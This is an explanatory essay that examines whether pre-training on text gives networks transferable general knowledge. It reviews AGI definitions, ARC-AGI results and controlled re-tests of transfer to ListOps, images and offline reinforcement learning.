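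Suppose a test has ten levels of difficulty, with the same number of tasks at each. One system solves every task up to level 5 and none above, while another solves half the tasks at every level. Their capability is the same, since both solve half the tasks, but the first system is more general. The second is more like a specialist who can solve some very hard problems but fails at some easy ones.

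BERT's accuracy on ListOps fell gradually as the expressions got longer, so its results look more like the second system's. A system that had mastered the rules up to some limit would score near 100% up to that limit and then drop. If pre-training on text adds a few points of accuracy at every length, it raises capability but leaves generality mostly unchanged.

This verdict depends on using length as the measure of difficulty. A long expression that uses only MAX may be easier for a network than a short sum, and ranking expressions by how hard they are for the network would give a different curve. ListOps is also a single kind of task, so even a perfect curve would show generality only within that kind of task.

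### A profile of human abilities

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that matches or exceeds the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated ..." It divides this standard into ten abilities, using a theory that psychologists built from a century of statistical work on human test scores. Each ability counts for 10% of the total score, and a score of 100% means AGI.

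| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

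These scores are for models from 2023 and 2025, and OpenAI has released several stronger ones since. They still show how uneven a capable model can be, since GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and none for storing new long-term memories.

ListOps would fit into a small part of this profile. It resembles one of the working-memory tests, which involves keeping a short list of digits in mind and updating it through a series of operations. A ListOps gain might count toward that test if the same model could also follow the test's instructions. The fine-tuned networks can't, so their gains would add nothing to the total.

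Unlike Chollet, Hendrycks and colleagues don't discount skill gained from huge amounts of data, so a model that has read most of the internet gets full credit for general knowledge. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that their definition also leaves open whether an ability counts if a model shows it only when prompted. The paper concludes that the systems tested in 2025 don't qualify as AGI, because the definition requires parity with people across the whole range of abilities. A model with no long-term memory but perfect scores on the other nine abilities would score 90% and still not qualify.

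### ARC-AGI and its current scores

Chollet also devised ARC-AGI, a series of tests meant to measure how well a system handles problems it hasn't seen before. The first two versions are visual puzzles on grids. A few examples show how one grid turns into another, and the system has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The third version is a set of small games with no stated rules or goal.

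ARC Prize, which runs the ARC-AGI tests, defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can. For ARC-AGI-3, it measures efficiency by counting actions. About 500 members of the public played the games. The human baseline for each level is the median number of actions taken by those who finished it. A score of 100% means completing every level in no more actions than the baseline.

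In spring 2026 the leading models could barely play ARC-AGI-3. GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that by September GPT-6 Astra had reached 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on its harness, the software that passes observations to a model and stores its notes. Faisal (2026) reported newer results in December in *ARC Prize 2026*.

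| Model | Standard harness | Harness with the provider's memory features |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

In the standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The other harness also keeps the model's earlier reasoning and condenses long conversations.

AI systems can also now solve most ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. Yi-Chia Chen's winning entry in the 2026 competition scored 91.25% on the hidden puzzles, up from 24.03% for the previous year's winner. ARC Prize is developing a fourth version, planned for early 2027, which will test whether a system can come up with new ideas.

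GPT-6 Astra learned the games more efficiently than people did by the test's own measure, using fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. But counting actions covers only the experience a system gains inside a game, and Chollet's 2019 definition of intelligence also takes into account what the system starts with. A language model has been trained on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, while a person has spent years seeing and handling objects. There is no agreed way to compare the two, so a perfect score doesn't establish that a model is as intelligent as a person under that definition.

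ARC Prize doesn't treat success on its own test as proof of general intelligence. It called GPT-6 Astra's result meaningful progress toward generalization but declined to call the model AGI, because the test's games are small and predictable and have fixed goals.

The ARC-AGI results are also evidence about how much text contributes. Language models that answered immediately, without reasoning first, did poorly even on ARC-AGI-1, so pre-training on text was not enough. Text is also not necessary for a respectable score. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained a small transformer from scratch on the puzzles alone, which took an hour and a half on one graphics card. Faisal mentions another network trained from scratch, with 76 million weights, that scored 35.69% on ARC-AGI-2. Both scores are well below those of the best language models but far above what the leading language models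 scored when these tests were new.

### Whether general intelligence exists at all

All of these definitions assume that generality is a real property that systems can have more or less of. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner, rejected that assumption on a podcast in December 2025, calling the concept of general intelligence "complete BS." Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect," according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*.

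Hassabis argued that a general system can in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He pointed out that people evolved to hunt and gather, yet invented chess, science and modern engineering. According to an account on the trading platform Webull, LeCun replied that the disagreement was largely semantic. He objected to using "general" to mean "human-level" because, he said, people are highly specialized. He added that the brain may be able to compute anything in theory, but it is very inefficient at most computational problems.

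A counting argument supports LeCun on this point. Suppose a brain can store $10^{15}$ bits, which gives it at most $2^{10^{15}}$ different states. Each state determines one function from inputs to outputs, so the brain can compute at most that many functions. But there are $2^{2^{50}}$ ways to answer yes or no to every combination of just 50 on-off inputs, and $2^{50}$ is about $1.13\times10^{15}$. The brain could therefore represent only a vanishingly small share of these functions.

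But nearly all of those functions are noise, with no pattern that anyone could use. Goldblum and colleagues made the same objection to applying the no-free-lunch theorem to real data. A system that can't learn such noise isn't greatly limited, and it could still learn a very wide range of problems that do have structure.

Hassabis's standard, by contrast, is too easy to meet. An ordinary computer can run any program if it has enough memory, but that doesn't make it intelligent. People differ from such a computer in how many structured problems they can learn with the time and data they have. LeCun could accept this description of people and still refuse to call their ability general intelligence.

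If LeCun is right about the word, the general knowledge claim needs only a small change. Its defenders could say that training on text widens the range of useful problems a system can learn, but they would still need evidence from a wide range of problems.

### Whether current models already have it

Noema's *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* argued in 2023 that language models had already achieved the key property of generality, even if later models would improve on them as modern computers improved on the first general-purpose ones.

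Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) make the fullest case in a *Nature* comment, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* They assume that people have general intelligence, and set aside the view that nobody has it, which they call coherent but too far removed from most discussion of AI. They then ask what we accept as evidence of general intelligence in a person, and apply the same standard to machines.

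Chen and three colleagues describe three levels of evidence for general intelligence, according to Johnson, who wrote for the University of California, where three of the four work. The lowest level requires basic literacy and adequate conversation. The middle level requires gold-medal performance at olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent practical and creative reasoning. The highest requires revolutionary scientific discoveries, which very few people make. Chen and colleagues judged that leading models had reached the lower two levels, and argued that general intelligence doesn't require the highest.

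They also criticized skeptics who move the standard each time a model meets it. This is a fair complaint about some skeptics, and it has become harder to dismiss since February, because by December AI had helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis. But a new standard is sometimes justified. A test can turn out to measure less than people hoped, and ARC Prize announced in advance that beating ARC-AGI-3 would not prove AGI.

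*Turing cycles* (2026), a philosophical reply, objects that the comment switches from "general intelligence" to "artificial general intelligence" as though they meant the same thing. Many people use AGI to mean a system that can do most human work, which requires more than intelligence that isn't confined to one area. The reply's larger objection is to the question itself.

Others disagreed about how good the models were. Fortune (2026) reported that in January 2026 Hassabis called them "nowhere near" human-level AGI. He said this before this year's largest advances, but tests on practical work still give the doubters some support. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard that Epoch expects of an employee. Many generally intelligent people would also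 fall short of that standard, so Hong's result is stronger evidence against the models' ability to replace workers than against Chen and colleagues' claim.

Even if Chen and colleagues are right, their argument does little to show that transfer is evidence of general intelligence. They relied on what current models can do across many subjects when people ask them. GPT-2 and T5-Small showed gains on ListOps, but they couldn't hold an adequate conversation, so they fail even the lowest level. Since these models plainly lacked general intelligence in Chen and colleagues' sense, such gains can't be a reliable sign of it. At most they might be an early sign of something that later developed into it.

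### What a test score can establish

In psychology, construct validity is the extent to which a test measures what it is supposed to measure. ListOps is supposed to measure hierarchical reasoning, but it allows shortcuts. Researchers could check how much these shortcuts matter by testing the same network on other nested problems, such as arithmetic with parentheses, and on problems of similar length with no nesting. If ListOps measures hierarchical reasoning, a network that improves on it should improve more on the nested problems than on the others.

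Hendrycks and colleagues tested many narrow abilities separately, so that a system can't easily use a strength in one to cover a weakness in another. This helps, but tests that psychologists validated on people may not work the same way on machines. For example, repeating a long string of digits is hard for people and reveals something about their memory, but it is trivial for a computer.

A system can score high on a valid test without having the ability it measures, if something else produces the score. In an April 2026 example from ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, ARC Prize built as much human intelligence as it could into a harness. The resulting system scored 95.3% on the public ARC-AGI-3 games, while the leading models at the time scored below 1% on the test by themselves. Most of the credit for that score belongs to the people who designed the harness.

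It is usually harder to tell how much each part of a system contributed to its score. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system built on an openly available language model that scored 87.22% on the ARC-AGI-2 public leaderboard and 75.56% on the ARC-AGI-3 one. The system runs several copies of the model, lets them write and test programs, and keeps files of confirmed and rejected rules. Frieder attributed the scores to many design and training choices together. The whole system can solve new puzzles, but we can't tell from its scores how much of that ability came from the text the model was trained on.

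The transfer experiments have a simpler version of the same problem, because reasoning, a matching operation or better-scaled weights could each produce the same increase in ListOps score.

Low scores can mislead as well. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, which had solved open problems in mathematics, did badly on these games. In the official harness, it lost its earlier reasoning as it played. When OpenAI let it keep that reasoning and condense long conversations, its score tripled, and it solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports still higher scores, achieved without changing any model's weights, by having the models write each game's rules as a program, check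 the program against what had happened so far, and plan with it.

Letting a model keep its own reasoning gives it no information about how to solve a game, so the resulting improvement is good evidence that the model already had the ability. But Zeng and colleagues' harness also supplies a method, so some of the improvement it produces may be due to the people who devised that method.

Lu and colleagues' frozen T5 did poorly on ListOps with a new input layer, but that may show only that the network couldn't use its input. Ballout and colleagues' mostly frozen T5-Small, which kept its own vectors for digits and words, did far better.

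## Whether the gains survive a fair comparison

The argument for general knowledge starts from the premise that networks pre-trained on text do better on ListOps, pixel images and protein folds than networks without that training. Testing this requires training two copies of the same network well, one starting from text-trained weights and the other from random weights. Neither study behind the claim did this for fully trained networks. Lu and colleagues took most of their from-scratch scores from smaller transformers, and Ballout and colleagues copied theirs from another paper.

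### A learning rate that decided the ranking

Lu and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.001 for every task except the protein one. Rothermel and colleagues suspected this choice had affected the results. They trained the 12-layer GPT-2 again with learning rates from 0.000001 to 0.01, evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, and ran each setting with three random seeds. The released code had no validation set, so they held back 10,000 training images from each image dataset to choose the learning rate and when to stop training. They skipped the bit tasks, which transformers had already solved perfectly, and the protein task, which the code didn't support.

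They also fixed the ListOps code, which had cut expressions off at 512 tokens and dropped the closing brackets, so no network could have solved the long ones. They extended GPT-2 to 2,000 positions to fit the full expressions.

The table gives the average accuracy at each network's best learning rate, with its standard error.

| Network | ListOps | MNIST digits | CIFAR-10 in patches | CIFAR-10 as pixels |
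|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen, random | 38.9 ± 0.3 | 98.0 ± 0.0 | 61.8 ± 0.2 | 44.2 ± 0.3 |
| Frozen, text | 46.1 ± 0.3 | 98.5 ± 0.1 | 66.3 ± 0.0 | 54.7 ± 1.4 |
| Fully trained, random | 57.6 ± 0.8 | 98.7 ± 0.0 | 77.8 ± 0.2 | 62.0 ± 0.7 |
| Fully trained, text | 56.3 ± 0.9 | 99.0 ± 0.0 | 77.7 ± 0.1 | 67.8 ± 0.3 |

Lu and colleagues were wrong, on these four tasks, to conclude that a frozen GPT-2 matches a transformer trained from scratch and that unfreezing it hurts performance. The frozen GPT-2 scored below the network trained from scratch on all four, by 11.5 points on ListOps and on CIFAR-10 patches, 7.3 on pixel images and 0.2 on MNIST. The original learning rate of 0.001 lies just below the point where the accuracy of fully trained networks collapses, and any lower rate that Rothermel and colleagues marked on the pixel task would have reversed the ranking. On ListOps, the four networks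 ranked in a different order at each rate Rothermel and colleagues tried between 0.00001 and 0.001.

One of the original findings held up. Frozen attention layers trained on text beat frozen random ones on all four tasks. Better tuning widened the gap from 2.5 points to 10.5 on pixel images and from about 4 to 7 on ListOps, although the repaired data probably also helped on ListOps. But researchers rarely have a reason to keep random layers frozen, so the comparison in the bottom two rows matters more.

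### What text adds when every weight can change

On ListOps, the random network scored 1.3 points higher than the text-trained one, a gap about the size of its standard error. On CIFAR-10 patches, the two scored the same. Text pre-training raised MNIST accuracy from 98.7% to 99.0%, eliminating almost a quarter of the errors.

The one large gain was on pixel images. Rothermel and colleagues give it as 4.8 points in their discussion, but the scores in their table differ by 5.8, so the smaller number is probably an error. When they repeated the test with DistilGPT2, a six-layer version of GPT-2, the scores were 65.5% with text pre-training and 59.7% without, also a gain of 5.8 points.

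Text pre-training also made learning faster on the image tasks. The text-trained network needed 53,000 gradient steps to match the frozen GPT-2's best score on pixel images, while the random network needed 180,000. The text-trained network was more than twice as fast on MNIST and about 1.6 times as fast on patches. But it was slower on ListOps, where it needed 190,000 steps and the random network needed 100,000. This weakens the claim that text teaches hierarchical reasoning, because such reasoning should help most on ListOps.

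The pixel gain seems to come more from easier training than from better generalization. The text-trained network ended up classifying 91% of its training images correctly and the random one 74%, a gap of 17 points. On new images the gap was about 5 points. The random network was still far from fitting its training data when training stopped at 300,000 steps, so longer training might have narrowed the gap.

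Amos and colleagues later ran the same kind of comparison with Pythia 70M, a 70-million-weight language model trained on the Pile, a large text collection. They fed in single characters or pixels instead of Pythia's usual tokens, so the text-trained copy had to adapt to unfamiliar inputs.

| Task | Pythia, random | Pythia, text | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| ListOps | 41.20% | 43.05% | 1.85 |
| CIFAR-10 as pixels | 52.55% | 67.41% | 14.86 |
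| Tracing a path in a small image | 74.31% | 80.05% | 5.74 |
| Film reviews | 69.29% | 83.41% | 14.12 |
| Citations between papers | 76.45% | 84.29% | 7.84 |

The last two tasks use English text, so gains there are expected. On ListOps, with 2,000 test expressions, the standard error of the difference is about 1.6 points, so a gain of 1.85 points could easily be due to chance. The gain on the pixel task is much too large to be due to chance.

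Pythia's gain is also two and a half times GPT-2's on the same photographs, yet the text-trained networks scored almost the same, 67.4% for Pythia and 67.8% for GPT-2. Most of the difference in gain comes from the random copies, which never saw any text. Pythia's reached only 52.6%, while GPT-2's reached 62.0%. The two networks differ in size and design, and probably in how they received the pixels, so we can't say which random copy is the better baseline.

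### How far a better start can take a small transformer

The original Long Range Arena transformers were much weaker than they needed to be. Amos and colleagues kept the model sizes that Tay and colleagues had used but added self-pretraining before training on the labels. In one version, they hid half the pixels of each image, 15% of the characters in the text tasks or 10% of the ListOps tokens, and trained the network to fill them in. In another, they trained it to predict the next token.

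Coser, Zollo and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding Self-Pretraining for Sequence Classification*, repeated these experiments, including the runs from scratch. They report each network's peak accuracy on held-out data, which slightly overstates how well every network performs.

| Task | From scratch, Tay | From scratch, Coser | Self-pretrained by filling in, Amos | Self-pretrained by predicting the next token, Amos |
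|---|---|---|---|---|
| ListOps | 36.4% | 40.2% | 59.8% | 59.2% |
| CIFAR-10 as pixels | 42.4% | 49.9% | 74.2% | 76.0% |
| Path in a small image | 71.4% | 67% | 88.5% | 88.5% |
| Film reviews | 64.3% | 65.3% | 89.3% | 88.8% |
| Citations | 57.5% | 77.6% | 88.6% | 90.4% |

Ordinary training choices account for 20 of the roughly 31 points gained on citations, but most of the gain on ListOps and pixel images came from self-pretraining. Extra computation doesn't seem to explain that gain either. Amos and colleagues trained a somewhat larger transformer for a fixed total of 150 passes through the images. It scored 75.0% when every pass was used for training on labels and 84.5% when a fifth of them were used for filling in pixels.

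A three-layer transformer trained on no text and no images from outside its task beat both GPT-2 and Pythia on pixel images by 6 to 9 points. The ListOps result is more surprising because the digits in those expressions are random, so a network can rarely work out a hidden one. It can presumably still learn where brackets and operators belong, and that seems to be a useful starting point.

### Why labels alone train attention badly

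Coser and colleagues found that these transformers hardly use their attention layers when they learn from labels alone. Freezing attention at its random starting values made no difference on ListOps, film reviews or citations, and it raised accuracy on pixel images from 50.3% to 53.5%. Path tracing was the only task where accuracy dropped, and it fell to chance.

In a one-layer transformer, most of the benefit of self-pretraining came from the query and key matrices, which determine where each position attends. The transformer scored 48.6% on pixel images when trained from scratch and 60.3% after self-pretraining. Copying only the query and key matrices from the self-pretrained network gave 60.7%, while copying everything else gave 50.2%. Self-pretraining had shaped these two matrices so that each position attended mostly to its neighbors.

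The reason labels fail to teach this is easiest to see in a single attention layer. Suppose that position $i$ gives weight $a_{ij}$ to the vector $X_j$, and that the network classifies the input from the average of its outputs over all $L$ positions. That average is

$$\frac{1}{L}\sum_{i}\sum_{j}a_{ij}X_j=\frac{1}{L}\sum_{j}\Big(\sum_i a_{ij}\Big)X_j.$$

It depends only on the total attention that each position receives. At the start, attention is nearly uniform. Now let every position shift a little attention from distant positions to near ones. Apart from the ends of the sequence, each position gains from its neighbors what it loses from everyone else, so the totals and the average stay the same. The label gives the network no reason to move in this direction. Filling in a hidden pixel does, because the answer depends on the output at one particular position. (GPT-2 classifies from its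 last position and not from an average, so this derivation doesn't carry over to it directly.)

If the network mostly lacks a preference for neighbors, an engineer can add one directly. Coser and colleagues subtracted a penalty from each attention score, proportional to the distance between the two positions. In a single run trained from scratch, accuracy on pixel images rose from 50.1% to 58.8%, a bigger gain than GPT-2 got from pre-training on text. The same penalty barely helped with path tracing, which depends on distant pixels. Zimerman and Wolf (2023), in *On the Long Range Abilities of Transformers*, had already improved transformers on the benchmark by building in locality and smoothness without extra trainable weights. *On the locality bias and results in the Long Range Arena* (2025) calls for redesigning the benchmark.

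This may also explain why text pre-training helped GPT-2 with pixels but not with patches. Nearby elements tend to be related both in text and in a row of pixels, and a language model learns to use that. When the input is a 4-by-4 patch, the input layer has already combined 16 neighboring pixels, so a learned focus on nearby elements adds less. Nobody has tested this explanation on GPT-2. One could do so by adding the distance penalty to GPT-2 and checking whether text pre-training still helps.

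### Ballout's numbers against stronger baselines

Ballout and colleagues compared their models with the best scores in the original Long Range Arena table, 37.3% on ListOps and 44.2% on pixel images. They did not compare them with randomly initialized versions of T5, BERT, BART or GPT-2. The next table compares their results with those of networks that others trained without text. MEGA is a transformer variant with a built-in moving average, which biases it toward nearby positions.

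| Network | Text? | ListOps | CIFAR-10 as pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best in the original benchmark | no | 37.3% | 44.2% |
| GPT-2, Rothermel | no | 57.6% | 62.0% |
| Self-pretrained transformer, Amos | no | 59.8% | 74.2% |
| MEGA, as listed by Amos | no | 63.1% | 90.4% |
| GPT-2, Ballout | yes | 43.2% (short) | 62.0% |
| BART, Ballout | yes | 62.5% (short) | 62.1% |
| BERT, Ballout | yes | 63.5% (short) | 57.5% |
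| T5, Ballout | yes | 64.2% | 58.5% |

The advantage of pre-training on text disappears on pixel images, where the best of the four language models scored 62.1% and a GPT-2 that started from random weights scored 62.0%. T5's lead on ListOps shrinks from 27 points to less than 7 against the randomly initialized GPT-2, and to about one point against MEGA. A one-point lead is within the margin of error for a test of 2,000 expressions.

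Tay and colleagues had warned that their scores could change with more tuning. They used one set of sizes for all their transformers, trained them on ListOps for only 5,000 steps, and gave the image networks three layers with roughly 100,000 weights in total, compared with T5's 220 million. They also said that other researchers could reuse the table only if they kept the model size the same and did no pre-training, and Ballout and colleagues met neither condition. Small changes to the setup also matter a great deal. When Tay and colleagues replaced the image network's input table with a convolution, which combines each pixel with those around it, accuracy rose from 42.4% to 75.3% without any pre-training.

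The new comparison has problems of its own, because it also runs across papers:

- **Sequence length.** Ballout's scores for GPT-2, BART and BERT come from the shorter ListOps expressions (200 to 500 tokens), which should be easier, though length made little difference to T5.
- **Tokenization.** Rothermel and colleagues gave the random GPT-2 brightness as a quantity, while Ballout's models received it as integers whose vectors they had learned from text.
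- **Size and design.** T5 has almost twice as many weights as GPT-2, and its encoder can look both forward and backward. GPT-2 can only look back.

The two GPT-2 results show how much such details matter. With text pre-training, the model scored 43.2% in Ballout's tests and 56.3% in Rothermel's, even though Rothermel's expressions were longer. Because the same pre-trained model's scores differ by 13 points between papers, T5's remaining lead of 6.6 points over a random GPT-2 is weak evidence that text pre-training helps, though not evidence that it doesn't. Training a randomly initialized T5 on the same inputs, with its own best learning rate, would settle the question and take little compute.

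### Is ListOps really unrelated to language?

Ballout and colleagues presented their tasks as not directly related to language, but also noted that ListOps was meant to simulate parsing. Nangia and Bowman designed ListOps for models that learn to parse sentences. They wanted a substitute for English that keeps the nesting of sentences but gives each expression only one correct parse.

The vocabulary isn't new to a language model either. Digits and brackets are common in text, and spreadsheet formulas and program code apply MAX and SUM to bracketed lists, as ListOps does. If T5 keeps its learned vectors, they may already contain some information about 7 being more than 3 and MAX being related to the largest. If pre-training on text does improve T5's results on ListOps, the task is still fairly similar to that text, so the gain would be weaker evidence of general knowledge than a gain on proteins.

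ListOps is the closest to language of the three tasks in the argument, which makes it more significant that neither GPT-2 nor Pythia clearly benefited from pre-training on text there when all the weights could change. However, both had to learn new input vectors, so they couldn't use what they had learned from text about digits and operator names. Researchers could test how much that knowledge helps T5 by giving each ListOps symbol the learned vector of a random word, which would keep the nesting but remove the familiar meanings. If T5's score fell sharply, most of its advantage would come from vocabulary.

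A score of around 60% also doesn't show that a network has learned to parse. On the original ListOps, an LSTM that reads the symbols in order scored up to 74.4%. Two kinds of network designed to discover the nesting themselves scored at most 64.8% and 61.0%. Nangia and Bowman trained each kind four times, and the parses from different runs matched each other hardly more than random trees would. A network given the correct parse scored 98.7%. *Ordered Memory* (2019) introduced a network that found the correct parse by itself and scored 99.9%.

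Those expressions differ from the long ones in the later benchmark, so the percentages aren't directly comparable. Still, a network that actually parsed the expressions should score close to 100%, and the better networks in these studies mostly end up between 56% and 64%, with or without pre-training on text. Rothermel's randomly initialized GPT-2 got only 58% of its own training expressions right, so it had never learned the rule, rather than learning it and failing to generalize.

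### How much of the premise is left

Text pre-training improved a fully trainable network's results on pixel sequences, by 6 points for GPT-2 and 15 for Pythia, and it helped Pythia trace paths, though neither task contains words. On ListOps and on images cut into patches, the controlled comparisons show little or no gain in accuracy.

None of these studies trained T5 with random starting weights on proteins, so it is still unknown whether the gain there would survive a fair comparison. Good starting weights may help on this task because it has so few training examples. When Amos and colleagues reduced the training data for S4, a network that uses a running memory in place of attention, the relative gain from self-pretraining grew to as much as 30%. That gain came from pre-training on the task's own inputs, however, so it doesn't show whether pre-training on text would help with proteins.

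The premise therefore holds for one of its three tasks, has little support on the second and lacks a proper test on the third. The pattern is also the opposite of what we would expect if the gains came from reasoning. Pre-training on text helped most with flattened photographs, where attending to nearby positions is very useful, and least with nested arithmetic, where a network has to calculate an answer.

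## Whether the pre-training data has to be language

A network pre-trained on Wikipedia may learn a new task better than one that starts from random weights, but this gain is poor evidence that it used knowledge from the text if pre-training on random numbers helps just as much. Researchers have made this comparison most thoroughly for control tasks, in which a network learns to move a simulated robot by training on recordings of earlier attempts.

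### Learning control from recordings

In reinforcement learning, an agent observes a state (such as the angles and speeds of a robot's joints), takes an action (a push on each joint) and receives a reward (points for moving forward). Usually it learns by trial and error. In offline reinforcement learning, it can't experiment and has to learn from a fixed set of recordings, many of which come from mediocre controllers.

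The Decision Transformer treats this as a prediction task, much like a language model's. Each moment in a recording becomes three tokens: the return-to-go $\hat R_t$, which is the total reward from that moment to the end, the state $s_t$ and the action $a_t$. A recording then looks like this:

$$\hat R_1,\,s_1,\,a_1,\,\hat R_2,\,s_2,\,a_2,\,\dots$$

If the rewards are 1, 0 and 2, the returns-to-go are 3, 2 and 2. The network learns to predict each action from what came before it. An engineer then gives the trained network a high return-to-go at the start, and it produces the kind of actions that led to high returns in the recordings. The standard version is tiny, with three layers and one attention head per layer, and it takes the last 20 moments as input.

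Most of the tests use D4RL, a public collection of recordings. Its simulated bodies include a one-legged hopper, a two-legged walker and a running "half-cheetah." A score of 0 matches random actions, and 100 matches an expert controller.

### Wikipedia as training for a robot

In *Can Wikipedia Help Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, Reid, Yamada and Gu (2022) trained a network the size of the Decision Transformer on about 100 million tokens of Wikipedia, then fine-tuned it on nine sets of recordings. They also fine-tuned GPT-2 and two other pre-trained networks on the same recordings.

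| Pre-training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 74.7 |
| Wikipedia, small network | 78.3 |
| Web text (GPT-2) | 80.1 |
| Matching captions to photographs (text half of CLIP) | 76.3 |
| Predicting the pixels of images (Image GPT) | 3.7 |

These are averages over three random seeds, except for the 74.7, which comes from the original Decision Transformer paper. One of the nine sets, a hopper set, accounts for more than 40% of the small network's gain.

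Reid and colleagues also reported that language pre-training made learning 3 to 6 times as fast. They measured this in wall-clock hours, and they timed the baseline with its original code but the pre-trained networks with their own code. The times they list show that learning was 4 to 5 times as fast for the small network and 2 to 3 times as fast for GPT-2.

They concluded that language and recorded behavior must have something in common. Both have a natural order, whereas an image has to be flattened into a line of pixels. They saw a hint of "some underlying universal structure across sequence modeling domains," and predicted that everyone would eventually use a pre-trained language model for offline reinforcement learning.

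Some of their own checks don't fit this reading well. Extending the context from 20 to 60 moments didn't help, with or without pre-training, even though text should teach a network to use long contexts. Freezing the attention and feed-forward layers after pre-training cut scores by 19 to 39%, to below those of a Decision Transformer trained from scratch. This suggests that what the small network got from Wikipedia was of little use for control until further training changed those layers. The effect of size is better evidence for their view. Larger networks did worse when trained from scratch, probably because they overfitted, but better when pre-trained on text.

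### Why image pre-training failed

The collapse to 3.7 suggests that something went wrong in training, so it is not strong evidence that language is special. If images had simply taught the network nothing useful, it should have scored about as well as a network with random weights, not near zero.

*On the Effect of Pre-training for Transformer in Different Modality* (Takagi, 2022) suggests that gradient clipping might explain part of Image GPT's failure. Training programs often clip gradients, which means that they shrink an update whenever its total size exceeds a limit. In Image GPT, the weights of the first layer norm had such large gradients that the total was usually at the limit, which left only tiny updates for the other weights. If this explanation is right, the difference between the text and image results is due more to one network's badly scaled gradients than to what a model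 can learn from images.

Takagi also repeated the language comparison on three sets of recordings, this time using a random network with GPT-2's design. GPT-2 scored 79.5 on the hopper and the random network scored 67.7, but on the walker and the half-cheetah their scores were within 0.2 points of each other.

Next, Takagi removed the history, so the networks had only the current moment as input. GPT-2 still scored 83.7 on the hopper, while the random network fell to −0.2. On the other two bodies, their final scores were again about equal, though GPT-2 learned faster. Takagi inferred that language pre-training had given GPT-2 "context-like information" that could substitute for the missing history.

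Weights learned from text can't contain what a particular hopper did a moment ago. More likely, the pre-trained weights made training easier, and the random network's run on the hopper failed. Takagi acknowledges using only one seed. Takagi also moved GPT-2's 12 layers, one at a time, into a random network, and all but one sped up early learning on the hopper. Since almost any layer helped, the benefit probably doesn't depend on a specific skill stored in one place.

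### A random chain beats Wikipedia

The strongest evidence against the language explanation comes from Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Pre-training with Synthetic Data Helps Offline Reinforcement Learning*. They replaced Wikipedia with a Markov chain, a random sequence in which each token depends only on the one before it. For each current token, they drew a random number $z$ between 0 and 1 for every possible next token and turned these numbers into probabilities with the softmax function, which divides each $e^{z}$ by the sum of all the $e^{z}$ values. They then kept the probabilities fixed.

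With three tokens, A, B and C, the draws and the resulting probabilities might look like this:

| Current token | Draws for A, B, C | Next is A | Next is B | Next is C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9, 0.2, 0.5 | 46% | 23% | 31% |
| B | 0.3, 0.1, 1.0 | 26% | 21% | 53% |
| C | 0.4, 0.7, 0.0 | 33% | 45% | 22% |

Starting from A, the chain might produce A, A, C, B, C, B. The network has to predict the next token, and the best it can do is learn the table.

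Wang and colleagues used 100 tokens, so every probability lies between about 0.6% and 1.6%, which leaves very little to learn. A perfect predictor would be as uncertain as someone choosing among 96 equally likely tokens, compared with 100 for a predictor without any information about the chain.

They added a four-legged body, for 12 sets of recordings in all, and ran each with 20 seeds.

| Pre-training | Average score |
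|---|---|
| None | 67.7 |
| Wikipedia, 80,000 updates | 69.9 |
| Random chain, 20,000 updates | 73.6 |
| Random chain, 1,000 updates | 70.5 |
| Independent random tokens | 71.3 |

Pre-training on the random chain improved the score by 5.9 points, and pre-training on Wikipedia improved it by 2.2. The standard error of these differences is about 0.6 points, so random variation in fine-tuning doesn't explain either improvement. Independent random tokens, which contain nothing to predict, did at least as well as Wikipedia.

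More structure in the data didn't help either. The score fell slightly, to 71.8, when each token depended on the previous five, and was 71.7 with a chain whose steps were far more predictable. In a separate comparison, Wang and colleagues skipped pre-training and gave the plain network 80,000 more updates on the recordings, as many as the other network had received on Wikipedia, and it scored 70.7.

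They also found that pre-training on Wikipedia sped up training much less than pre-training on the chain did. The plain network took 14,100 updates to reach 90% of its final score, the network pre-trained on Wikipedia took 13,200, and the one pre-trained on the chain took 9,600. Each update took longer in the Wikipedia version because of extra training objectives that Reid and colleagues had added, so that network probably took more time to reach 90% than the plain one.

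These scores are averages over the end of training. Reid and colleagues had reported the best score at any point in training, which can be found only by trying the controller out, and offline learning doesn't allow that. The differences are smaller by that measure (82.0 without pre-training, 82.8 with Wikipedia and 84.7 with the chain), but the order is the same.

Wang and colleagues found that weights pre-trained on the chain changed more during fine-tuning than weights pre-trained on Wikipedia, and still gave better results. This suggests that the chain doesn't help by leaving the weights close to their final values.

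### The same gain without a transformer

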